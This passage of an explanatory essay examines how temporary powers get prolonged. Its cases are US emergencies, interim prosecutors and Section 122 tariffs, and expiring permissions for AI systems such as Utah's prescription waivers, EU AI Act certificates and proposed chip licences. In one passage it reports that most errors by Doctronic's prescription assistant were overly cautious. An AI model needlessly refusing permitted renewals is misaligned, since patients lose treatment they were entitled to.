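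The National Emergencies Act originally let a majority in both houses of Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not make law by such votes, and since 1985 Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency on the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Since an override takes two-thirds of each house, a president with the support of 34 senators can keep an emergency going for as long as he holds office.

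The act also required each house to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end. Congress mostly ignored this requirement for decades, without consequence. An emergency still expires after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue, but renewal has become routine, much as software renews its access with a refresh token. Under the EU's AI Act, some of the European Commission's powers similarly continue unless Parliament or the member states object.

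### Interim prosecutors and the 120-day limit

The president nominates US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors for their districts, and the Senate confirms them. When a post is vacant, the attorney general may appoint an interim US attorney for 120 days, after which the district's judges may appoint someone. Congress removed the 120-day limit in 2006 and restored it the following year, after the dismissal of several US attorneys caused a scandal.

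The law doesn't explicitly state whether the attorney general can make a second 120-day appointment when the first runs out. In eastern Virginia, the attorney general appointed Erik Siebert in January 2025, and the judges kept him on after his 120 days. After he left in September, the attorney general appointed Lindsey Halligan for what the government treated as a new term. Halligan quickly obtained indictments of two opponents of the president, former FBI director James Comey and New York attorney general Letitia James.

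In November 2025 a federal judge threw out both cases, holding that the 120 days had started with Siebert's appointment and so the attorney general's power to fill the post had ended in May. On the government's reading, it could appoint one person after another for 120 days each, and the Senate might never vote. The Justice Department took the matter to an appeals court in September 2026 (Goudsward, 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases against Trump*). Two of the three judges there appeared to agree that the improper appointment had doomed the cases, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*.

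In Nevada, the administration changed the job title instead. Sigal Chattah became interim US attorney in April 2025. She resigned just before her 120-day term ended, and wrote in her resignation letter that she looked forward to "continuing to lead" the office. The attorney general appointed her to the office's second-ranking post, first assistant. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally lets the first assistant to a vacant office act as its head. Sutherland (2026) explains in *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals Court Fight* that the move prevented Nevada's judges from choosing a replacement.

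A district judge disqualified Chattah from several cases in September 2025, and in August 2026 an appeals court unanimously agreed, holding that somebody who becomes first assistant after a vacancy arises cannot fill it in this way. But the ruling is on hold, and *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* (Sheehan, 2026) reported on 20 November that Chattah was still in the office, nearly sixteen months after her 120 days ran out. The White House has nominated somebody else for the permanent post, but the Senate has not yet confirmed the nominee, according to *Appeals court says Trump-appointed US attorney in Nevada can't legally serve* (Hill, 2026).

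Other courts have reached similar results. In August another appeals court found that John Sarcone was serving unlawfully in northern New York when he sent subpoenas to Letitia James's office (CBS News, *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*, 2026). The government has asked the Supreme Court to reverse that decision. Its petition, Sauer, Duva and colleagues' *United States v. Office of the New York State Attorney General*, covers first assistants and a further route, in which someone other than the acting US attorney is given all the duties that the law allows others to perform. It doesn't cover whether 120-day terms can follow one another. The justices were due to consider the New York and Nevada petitions on 4 December 2026.

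The government argues that administrations of both parties have relied on first assistants for 25 years without serious objection, and that the Nevada ruling affects offices handling more than 8,000 cases a year. It also complains that Nevada's two Democratic senators could use a Senate custom to block a nominee, however long the post stayed empty. Still, the 1998 law and the 120-day limit would achieve very little if a resignation letter and a new title were enough to get round both.

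The remedies differed, which matters for anyone drafting a grant. In Nevada, the judge removed Chattah from the cases but let the indictments stand because other prosecutors with valid authority had worked on them. Halligan had presented the Comey case to the grand jury alone, so her invalid appointment left the indictment with no valid basis.

### The 150-day tariff

Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president put a surcharge of up to 15 percent on imports to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems. The surcharge must end within 150 days unless Congress extends it by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) traces these limits to the 10 percent surcharge that President Nixon imposed in 1971 and ended after 127 days, when other countries had agreed to a cheaper dollar.

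No president used the power in Section 122 until February 2026. On the 20th, the Supreme Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not authorise the tariffs President Trump had imposed under it. He announced a 10 percent surcharge under Section 122 the same day.

Commentators soon saw a possible way around the time limit. According to Axios' *Trump signals new tariffs plan. Here's how Section 122 works* (2026), the president could in theory let the tariffs lapse, declare a new balance-of-payments emergency and start another 150 days. The statute's wording on duration does not mention a second proclamation. Bridges reported in *Trump's global tariffs set to expire soon* that trade insiders still considered a restart possible in July. Wiseman (2026) wrote in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* that Congress was unlikely to extend the tariffs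 with elections coming and voters angry about prices.

The president did not re-declare. The administration had said from the start that it would use the 150 days to prepare tariffs under other laws. New tariffs under Section 301 of the same act took effect at the moment the surcharge expired on 24 July, according to Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026). The administration set them at 10 or 12.5 percent on goods from 60 trading partners, which supply about 99.4 percent of American imports, on the ground that these partners had failed to keep out products of forced labour. The law firm Morgan Lewis says in *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026) that the change preserved much of the programme's structure and economic effect. Bloomberg's headline was *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers* (2026).

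Fritz (2026), in *The US tariff level barely moves as Section 122 lapses*, measured how much had changed:

| | 21 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average US tariff, weighted by trade | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Part due to Section 122 | 2.6 points | None |
| Part due to Section 301 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
| Spread between countries' tariff advantages (middle half) | 1.3 points | 5.6 points |

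A separate tariff on Brazil, which began on 22 July, accounts for some of the increase under Section 301. The first row suggests that the expiry made no difference, but the last row suggests that it did, because a nearly uniform surcharge gave way to duties that differ considerably between countries. Leaving aside China and Brazil, the new forced-labour duty also exempts 65 percent of the trade it might have covered. Section 301 requires an investigation and findings, which Section 122 does not, so the deadline forced the government to produce reasons that a court can examine, though it did not lower the average tariff.

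It also replaced a short term with a long one. A Section 301 measure ends after four years unless an industry that benefits from it asks for it to continue, so renewal starts with the people who have the most to gain.

Another weakness of short terms is that they can end before the courts have finished, as this episode showed. The trade court ruled two to one on 7 May that the surcharge was unlawful because the trade deficits the president had cited were not balance-of-payments deficits under the 1974 law. But the court refused to block the surcharge for everyone and issued only a limited order, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Court Rules Against Section 122 Tariffs*. NFFS's *CIT Limits Injunction in Section 122 Tariff Case* reports that an appeals court then suspended even that order while it considered the case. The government kept collecting the surcharge until the 150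 days ended.

Importers are now trying to get the money back. A proposed class action filed on 2 December seeks refunds from more than $31 billion (James, 2026, *Trump's Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*). Any refund would go to the businesses that paid the duty, not automatically to their customers. An expiry date limits only future use of a power, so if people may suffer losses before anyone can rule on whether the use was lawful, the grant also needs a way to repay them.

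### Rules against prolonging, and where they do harm

These cases suggest four rules for keeping temporary power temporary. Each would have stopped at least one of the manoeuvres above, but can do damage if the drafter allows no exceptions.

**The holder cannot renew its own power.** This rule would stop the president from renewing emergencies by yearly notice, and would have stopped Appius Claudius from prolonging his own power. But an outside body may fail to act for unrelated reasons, as when one senator's objection let the chemical-site protections lapse. If Congress had to renew some fifty emergencies a year, many of them supporting sanctions, a similar delay could release frozen assets that nobody could recover. The outside body should therefore have to vote by a set date, and no single member should be able to block the vote. Section 122 gives Congress no such procedure. The holder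 could also have one short extension, of perhaps thirty days, in case the legislature cannot meet.

**Successive terms count together.** The Virginia judge read the 120-day limit this way. Europe's Schengen area similarly limits short-stay visitors to 90 days in any 180, and leaving for a weekend does not restart the count. The rule does harm when a new need arises. If an interim prosecutor dies on day 118, the attorney general has two days left to fill the post. That is tolerable only because the judges can appoint someone next, and without that alternative the office would stand empty.

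A drafter also has to decide whether a new holder restarts the count. Machiavelli feared generals whose soldiers had become loyal to them, so he would have started the count again with each new commander. The 120-day rule protects the Senate's part in appointments, so it has to add together the days served by different people. If the wholesaler replaces a faulty purchasing agent with another vendor's product, counting the old agent's days would punish the firm for fixing the problem. If the same vendor supplies the same software under a new name, the count should continue.

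**Further terms need a gap or a larger majority.** A token gap achieves nothing. If a grant lasts *T* days and a gap of *G* days must follow, the power is in force for a share of the time equal to

T/(T + G)

If 150-day tariffs can be reimposed after a one-day gap, they can be in force 99 percent of the time. Reducing that to half would require a gap as long as the term. A gap is also unsuitable when the danger continues, as the siege near Naples did. Some constitutions therefore require a larger majority for extensions instead. In South Africa, parliament can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority, for up to three months, but each later extension needs 60 percent. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) raising the requirement in steps to 80 percent.

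Requiring a larger majority for each renewal rests on the assumption that emergencies become less genuine with time. Ukraine's parliament has had to renew martial law repeatedly since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, usually for 90 days at a time. Under Ackerman's rule, just over a fifth of its members could have ended martial law in the middle of the war by refusing to renew it. A fixed 60 percent threshold, with a fresh statement of the facts at each renewal, would be safer there.

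**Substance counts, whatever the label.** A court applying this rule asks what power somebody has and for how long, and ignores the job title or section number. It would treat Chattah's second post as a continuation of her first. But it can be hard to tell whether two grants are the same. The July duties continued the surcharge if judged by the average tariff, but were new if judged by which countries gained and lost. A strict version of the rule could have prevented the United States from acting against forced labour merely because an earlier tariff had covered the same goods. Under that version, importers could not have known which duties were valid until a court had compared them.

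A better, narrower test is whether the new grant meets all the requirements of its own legal basis, on evidence that would have been good enough if the old grant had never existed. The first assistant's appointment in Nevada fails this test because its only apparent purpose was to keep the same person in charge. The Section 301 duties might pass if the findings about forced labour are sound. The duties' timing and near-universal reach are reasons for a court to examine those findings closely.

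### The purchasing agent's extra allowance

The wholesaler can easily make a temporary power permanent by granting it repeatedly. In an invented example, the manager gives the purchasing agent an extra $2,000 a week for the six weeks before a summer fair. The allowance expires on time, but the manager grants it again for six weeks in September, for a trade show, and for six weeks in November, for Christmas. Each request is reasonable. By the end of the year the agent has had a weekly limit of $7,000 for 18 weeks, allowing up to $36,000 of extra spending, though nobody has decided that this should be its ordinary limit.

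The firm could allow at most eight weeks of extra spending in any 26-week period, across all occasions and versions of the agent. The manager can grant those weeks alone. Anything more needs approval from the finance director, who sees the new request alongside all the allowances from the past year. If prices stay high all winter, the finance director may conclude that the ordinary limit of $5,000 is no longer enough. The director should then raise that limit openly and keep it subject to the usual monthly review.

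## Expiring permissions that governments give to AI systems

Governments have also begun to put expiry dates on permissions for AI systems. Utah lets an AI program renew prescriptions under a one-year waiver, and the European Union limits some safety certificates for AI products to four or five years. A company usually holds the permission, but patients, job applicants and passers-by bear much of the risk and have no vote on renewal. Their protection depends on who makes that decision and on what happens to the permission if nobody makes it.

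### Utah's one-year waivers

American law normally lets only licensed professionals authorise prescriptions. In 2024, Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement.

In October 2025, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant. The contract, which the office published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets the assistant renew prescriptions for common medicines, such as blood-pressure drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. A clinician must have prescribed the medicine first, and controlled substances are excluded. The division promises not to treat these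 renewals as unlicensed practice, but patients keep their right to sue. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

Oversight loosens in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

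Even if physicians found no serious error in the 1,250 cases from the first two phases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.24 percent, or 24 errors in the next 10,000 renewals. A 5 percent sample of those renewals would have about a 30 percent chance of missing all 24. Safety in the last phase therefore depends partly on pharmacists and patients noticing mistakes.

The contract lists measures of success, such as how often physicians agree with the assistant, but sets no pass mark for them. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions, sets pass marks. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with the system in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases, which allows four disagreements, and in 99 percent of the next 1,000. An agreement rate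 counts a needless refusal and a dangerous approval equally. This matters because slides from the State of Utah report that most errors by Doctronic's assistant have been overly cautious.

#### What has happened to the Doctronic waiver

The twelve-month term began when the parties signed, but the assistant did not start serving patients until January 2026. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that a physician or other licensed practitioner still had to authorise every prescription renewal, and that the office had no robust evidence of benefit because most measures of benefit were due in later phases. Nearly half the term had passed by then. Starting the term with the first patient would have left more time to gather evidence before the decision on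 renewing the agreement.

In a letter on 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot, complained that it had learned of the agreement late, and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged the next day that eleven of the board's fourteen members had signed the letter. The state refused, saying that the assistant was "operating safely at the standard of care" and that physicians were still overseeing it, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the office, but it has no veto.

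The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has made the contract stricter in two ways, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval to move to the second phase, whereas the earlier threshold was 250 prescriptions in total. This is an improvement because a good record with cholesterol pills is weak evidence about drugs for an irregular heartbeat. The office also removed two medicines from the list, the headache drug butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

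Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026. The agreement does not renew automatically, according to the same page, which records neither an extension nor a refusal. The contract allows one extension of up to twelve months. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May, raised the limit for such agreements to two extensions, so a temporary waiver can now last three years. The law also requires the office to audit pilots regularly.

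The office decides on extensions. Under *Utah Admin. Code R166-72-7* (2024), it may consider whether the company's participation has helped the programme, what more the state could learn, any coming AI legislation and "any other relevant factor". Safety isn't listed, so the office can consider it only as another relevant factor. The office's duties also include encouraging companies to deploy AI, so its position resembles that of the manager who bought the purchasing agent and then reviews it. A better rule would require the office to obtain the medical board's written opinion before each extension and respond to it publicly.

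If the waiver lapses, the old rule applies again at once, and Doctronic has 30 days to submit a final report. The contract has no transition period for patients, although those who have just had a prescription renewed will have one to three months' supply while they find a doctor.

#### Prescribing for the first time

Utah's agreement with Nolla Health goes further by letting the company's AI system start a treatment. The system can prescribe only approved creams and other topical medicines, and only to adults whose acne isn't severe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, physicians review decisions daily after the system issues them, and later they check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

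The office gives a different description of its stages for such pilots, in which two physicians must approve each prescription at first. The company can apply for lighter review only after the system reaches at least 95 percent agreement and has never failed to stop when the rules required it. Nolla already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations. If that figure holds up, the agreement threshold will rarely delay the company, and the rule about failures to stop is the more useful safeguard.

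Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises questions under federal law, including whether the system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the renewal programme. That position has no expiry date, so the agency could reverse it at any time or leave it in place for years without examining the results.

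### Certificates under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers of some AI systems that it classes as high-risk to get a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. *Article 44* of the Act limits these certificates to five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, and four years for a separate list of sensitive uses. Suppliers can apply to extend a certificate for up to the same period again, which requires a reassessment.

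These certificates expire and are demanding to renew, but fewer systems need them than the Act's reputation suggests. Suppliers can assess most systems on the list of sensitive uses themselves, including those that rank job applicants, and these systems need no certificate. Only biometric systems on that list, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu also question whether several of the procedures suit AI, because the Act borrows them from older product laws that don't adequately cover risks specific to AI.

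If the body that issued a certificate loses the right to issue them, the Act allows the certificate to stay valid temporarily. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36* sets out one route. A national authority has to confirm that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body has to take responsibility for the system and finish its own assessment within twelve months. The authority can extend the certificate's provisional validity by three months at a time, for up to a year in total. The supplier therefore doesn't lose its product because of the issuer's failure, but it can't rely on the old certificate indefinitely.

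The EU amended the Act in a regulation of 8 July 2026, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises. The main effect on certificates is delay, because the high-risk requirements now apply from December 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission's proposal for the amendments did not change the four- and five-year limits. A four-year certificate issued when the requirements start to apply in December 2027 would not need renewal until December 2031, so Europe will have no evidence for years about how strict the reassessments are.

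### Tests that the tester can extend

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets a supplier test a high-risk system on real people before it meets all the requirements. The supplier submits a plan to a national authority, and participants generally have to give informed consent. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more.

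The term is short, but the supplier can extend it by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why it needs more time. The extension does not need the authority's approval, though the authority can stop the test. Even the original plan counts as approved if the authority fails to answer within 30 days, unless national law requires an express decision. In some countries, a test could therefore run for a full year without any official expressly approving it.

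According to the European Parliament's summary, the 2026 amendments extend real-world testing of AI to more regulated products, including vehicles and aircraft. Automatic approval would be harder to defend for these products than for hiring tests, because a mistaken hiring decision may be reversible but a collision isn't.

### A power that renews itself

The Act also gives the Commission power to change parts of the law without a full legislative procedure. For example, it can add uses to the high-risk list or change the amount of computing above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

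Article 97 grants this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, so by about November 2028. The power then renews automatically every five years unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects at least three months before a period ends. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments did not change this default.

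The power continues after the five-year period unless its opponents assemble a majority, whereas under a sunset clause its supporters would need a majority to renew it. Revoking such a power takes a majority of all 720 members of Parliament, and objecting to its extension would presumably take the same. If 340 members voted against an extension and 160 for it, with everyone else absent, the power would continue.

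Letting the power continue by default is tolerable here. If it lapsed by accident, Europe would be stuck with an old list of high-risk uses as the technology changed. Parliament and the Council can also block each change the Commission makes, and can revoke the power at any time. But the five-year date works as a scheduled review, so it shouldn't reassure anyone who wants the power to be temporary.

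### From three-year approvals to continuous ones

An American federal agency may not run an information system, including one that contains AI, until a senior official accepts the security risk in writing. This decision is called an *authorisation to operate*. For many years agencies had to repeat it at least every three years, and sooner after a significant change.

Critics argued that the renewals produced paperwork instead of security. John Streufert, then the State Department's chief information security officer, told a Senate subcommittee in 2009 that the department had spent $133 million over six years on this paperwork for about 150 major systems, or nearly $900,000 per system. New software flaws appear constantly, so a report could be out of date within days. The department tried scanning its computers every few days instead and giving each office a risk score. Streufert reported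 that measured risk on its main unclassified network fell by about 90 percent in a year.

The White House budget office told agencies in 2011 that continuous monitoring could replace the three-year renewal. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (2018) lets the responsible official drop the expiry date if monitoring is good enough. The official then reviews the risk at intervals the agency chooses and whenever a specified event occurs.

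The case for the change is strong for anything a scanner can measure, because a missing patch needs attention this week, not at a renewal two years away. But the Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that the State Department's scores covered only Windows computers and left out other equipment on the same network, so the reported fall in risk applied only to those computers.

Continuous authorisation also removes the date on which a system must stop unless somebody justifies keeping it. A scanner can confirm that an AI system for sorting benefit claims has all its patches, but not that the agency still needs it or that its decisions are still fair. An official who has to sign a new authorisation might ask about both. Agencies could keep continuous monitoring for technical faults and add a short renewal every two or three years that covers only what scanners can't check, such as need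 and fairness. If the renewal reused the monitoring data, it should cost far less than the old procedure.

### AI laws with an end date

Some legislatures have put expiry dates on the laws that authorize these permissions. Utah's 2024 AI law, which created the office that grants the waivers, was due to expire in May 2025 until the legislature moved the date to July 2027. Unless lawmakers extend it again, Nolla's pilot will outlast the office supervising it by about three months. Capability tokens avoid this problem because a delegated grant cannot run longer than its parent, and Utah could write the same rule into its agreements.

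France's experience is a better test of whether a sunset leads to a real decision. A law of May 2023 let the authorities use AI to analyse video from public cameras around large events, including the 2024 Olympics. It allowed the software to look for eight things, such as abandoned bags and surges in a crowd, but not to recognise faces. The law required an independent evaluation before the permission expired on 31 March 2025.

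The evaluators found that the software worked fairly well at spotting people in forbidden areas but poorly at spotting abandoned objects. Parliament nevertheless voted for an extension in a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. The government then included a new extension, to the end of 2027, in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

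The sunset produced public evidence and a gap in the authority, which an open-ended law probably would not have. But the mixed results did not persuade the government to give up the power, and a rule about legislative procedure stopped the first extension. An evaluation would have more influence if the law set in advance the result needed to justify renewal. For example, this law could have let each of the eight uses continue only if the software met a set error rate for that use.

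AI *sandboxes*, programmes that let companies test products under relaxed rules, often have longer terms than Utah's. Texas allows up to 36 months, with more time for good cause. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, as Hooper Lundy explains. Each term would last two years, so a company would need four renewals to reach ten. A protection waived for a decade may be hard to restore, because by then the company will have customers, employees and investors who depend on the waiver.

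### Chips that need a renewed licence

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, but smugglers can resell a chip after a lawful sale. Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence. James Petrie set out one version in a 2024 paper on "offline licensing", and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, examined the idea the same year. It would work roughly like this:

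1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a public key for checking licences.
2. The authority signs a licence for that chip, which permits a set amount of computing.
3. The chip's built-in software checks the signature and counts how much computing the chip has done.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence.

The chip counts its own work instead of relying on a clock, because an owner could set a clock back. The owner can load the licence as a file, so the chip needs no internet connection.

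If each licence covers about 90 days of normal use, a stolen chip would work for another 45 days on average. Without licensing, a new chip might give the thief five years of use, so licensing would remove about 97 percent of its value. This protection is lost if a smuggler can renew through a front company, so renewal has to include some check on where the chip is and who is using it.

#### Security and trade objections

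Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. Supporters can reply that an offline licence doesn't need a remote off switch, because the chip stops when its allowance runs out. If thieves stole the authority's signing key, they could keep chips running that should have stopped, but the key alone would not let them shut down a hospital's computers.

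The owner of a chip that needs a renewed licence has physical access to it, and can still spend months looking for a flaw that lets them bypass the licence check. Petrie's design depends on preventing owners from reinstalling older, flawed software, and a flaw in the hardware could be impossible to repair. Renewals could also fail by accident. If one in a thousand failed in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 100 chips would stop, and some of them might be running a job that needs all its chips at once. Renewing early would help, as would slowing a chip instead of stopping it. Nvidia's software for sharing a chip among several users already loses performance when it has no valid licence.

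The trade objection is harder to answer. A foreign buyer would know that the US government could disable its data centre over a few months by refusing renewals, and might buy Chinese chips instead. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged remote-shutdown features in one of its chips, which Nvidia denied existed. The United States could offer trusted buyers much longer licences, or let an international body issue them. But the scheme depends on someone being able to withhold renewals, so no design can remove that risk for buyers.

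Renewable chip licences remain a proposal. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips and a study of further mechanisms. Location checks would reveal some smuggling but would not disable the chips. They therefore avoid the worst effects of a licence lapsing by mistake, but the government would still have to recover the smuggled chips.

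### Do the terms keep pace with new models?

The last column assumes, for illustration, that a vendor replaces its model every six months.

| Permission | Term | Who renews, and on what evidence | If nobody acts | New models per term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah waiver | 12 months, with up to two extensions | The AI office, mainly on what the state has learned and could still learn | It ends | 2 |
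| EU certificate | Up to 4 or 5 years | A notified body, after a reassessment | It ends | 8 to 10 |
| EU real-world test | 6 months, with up to 6 more | The supplier, by notice with an explanation | It ends | 1 |
| Commission's power to amend the AI Act | 5 years | Nobody needs to; the Commission reports on its use | It continues | 10 |
| Old federal authorisation | 3 years | A senior official, after a security assessment | It ends | 6 |
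| Continuous federal authorisation | No fixed term | A senior official, from monitoring data | It continues | No limit |
| French video analysis | About 22 months | Parliament, after an independent evaluation | It ended | 3 or 4 |
| Chip licence (proposed) | A set amount of computing | A licensing authority, after checking the location and user | The chip stops or slows | Not applicable |

Only the European test has a term as short as the assumed life of a model, and its renewal is one of the weakest. Cutting certificates to six months would not solve the problem, because a notified body can take more than a year to assess a medical device, and by then the certificate would have expired.

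The AI Act instead requires a new assessment whenever a system is substantially modified, however much time is left on its certificate. If a system keeps learning after sale, the supplier can describe future changes in advance, and those covered by the first assessment don't count as substantial. This is close to Zhang and Zhang's list of changes that can be made without ending a grant. The Act's rule depends on suppliers recognising and reporting substantial changes, which they have a financial reason not to do.

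Doctronic's contract has no such rule. The company is expected to feed clinical results back into the AI's training, but a new version doesn't have to repeat the first phase. Physicians could therefore approve 250 renewals by one model, and a different model could then work with lighter supervision. Utah could fix this by sending every group of medicines back to the first phase whenever Doctronic replaces the model. If there are nine groups and a check takes five minutes, each replacement would require 2,250 checks and about 190 hours of physicians' time. Doctronic could afford that twice a year, and the expense would discourage it from replacing the model for a trivial improvement.
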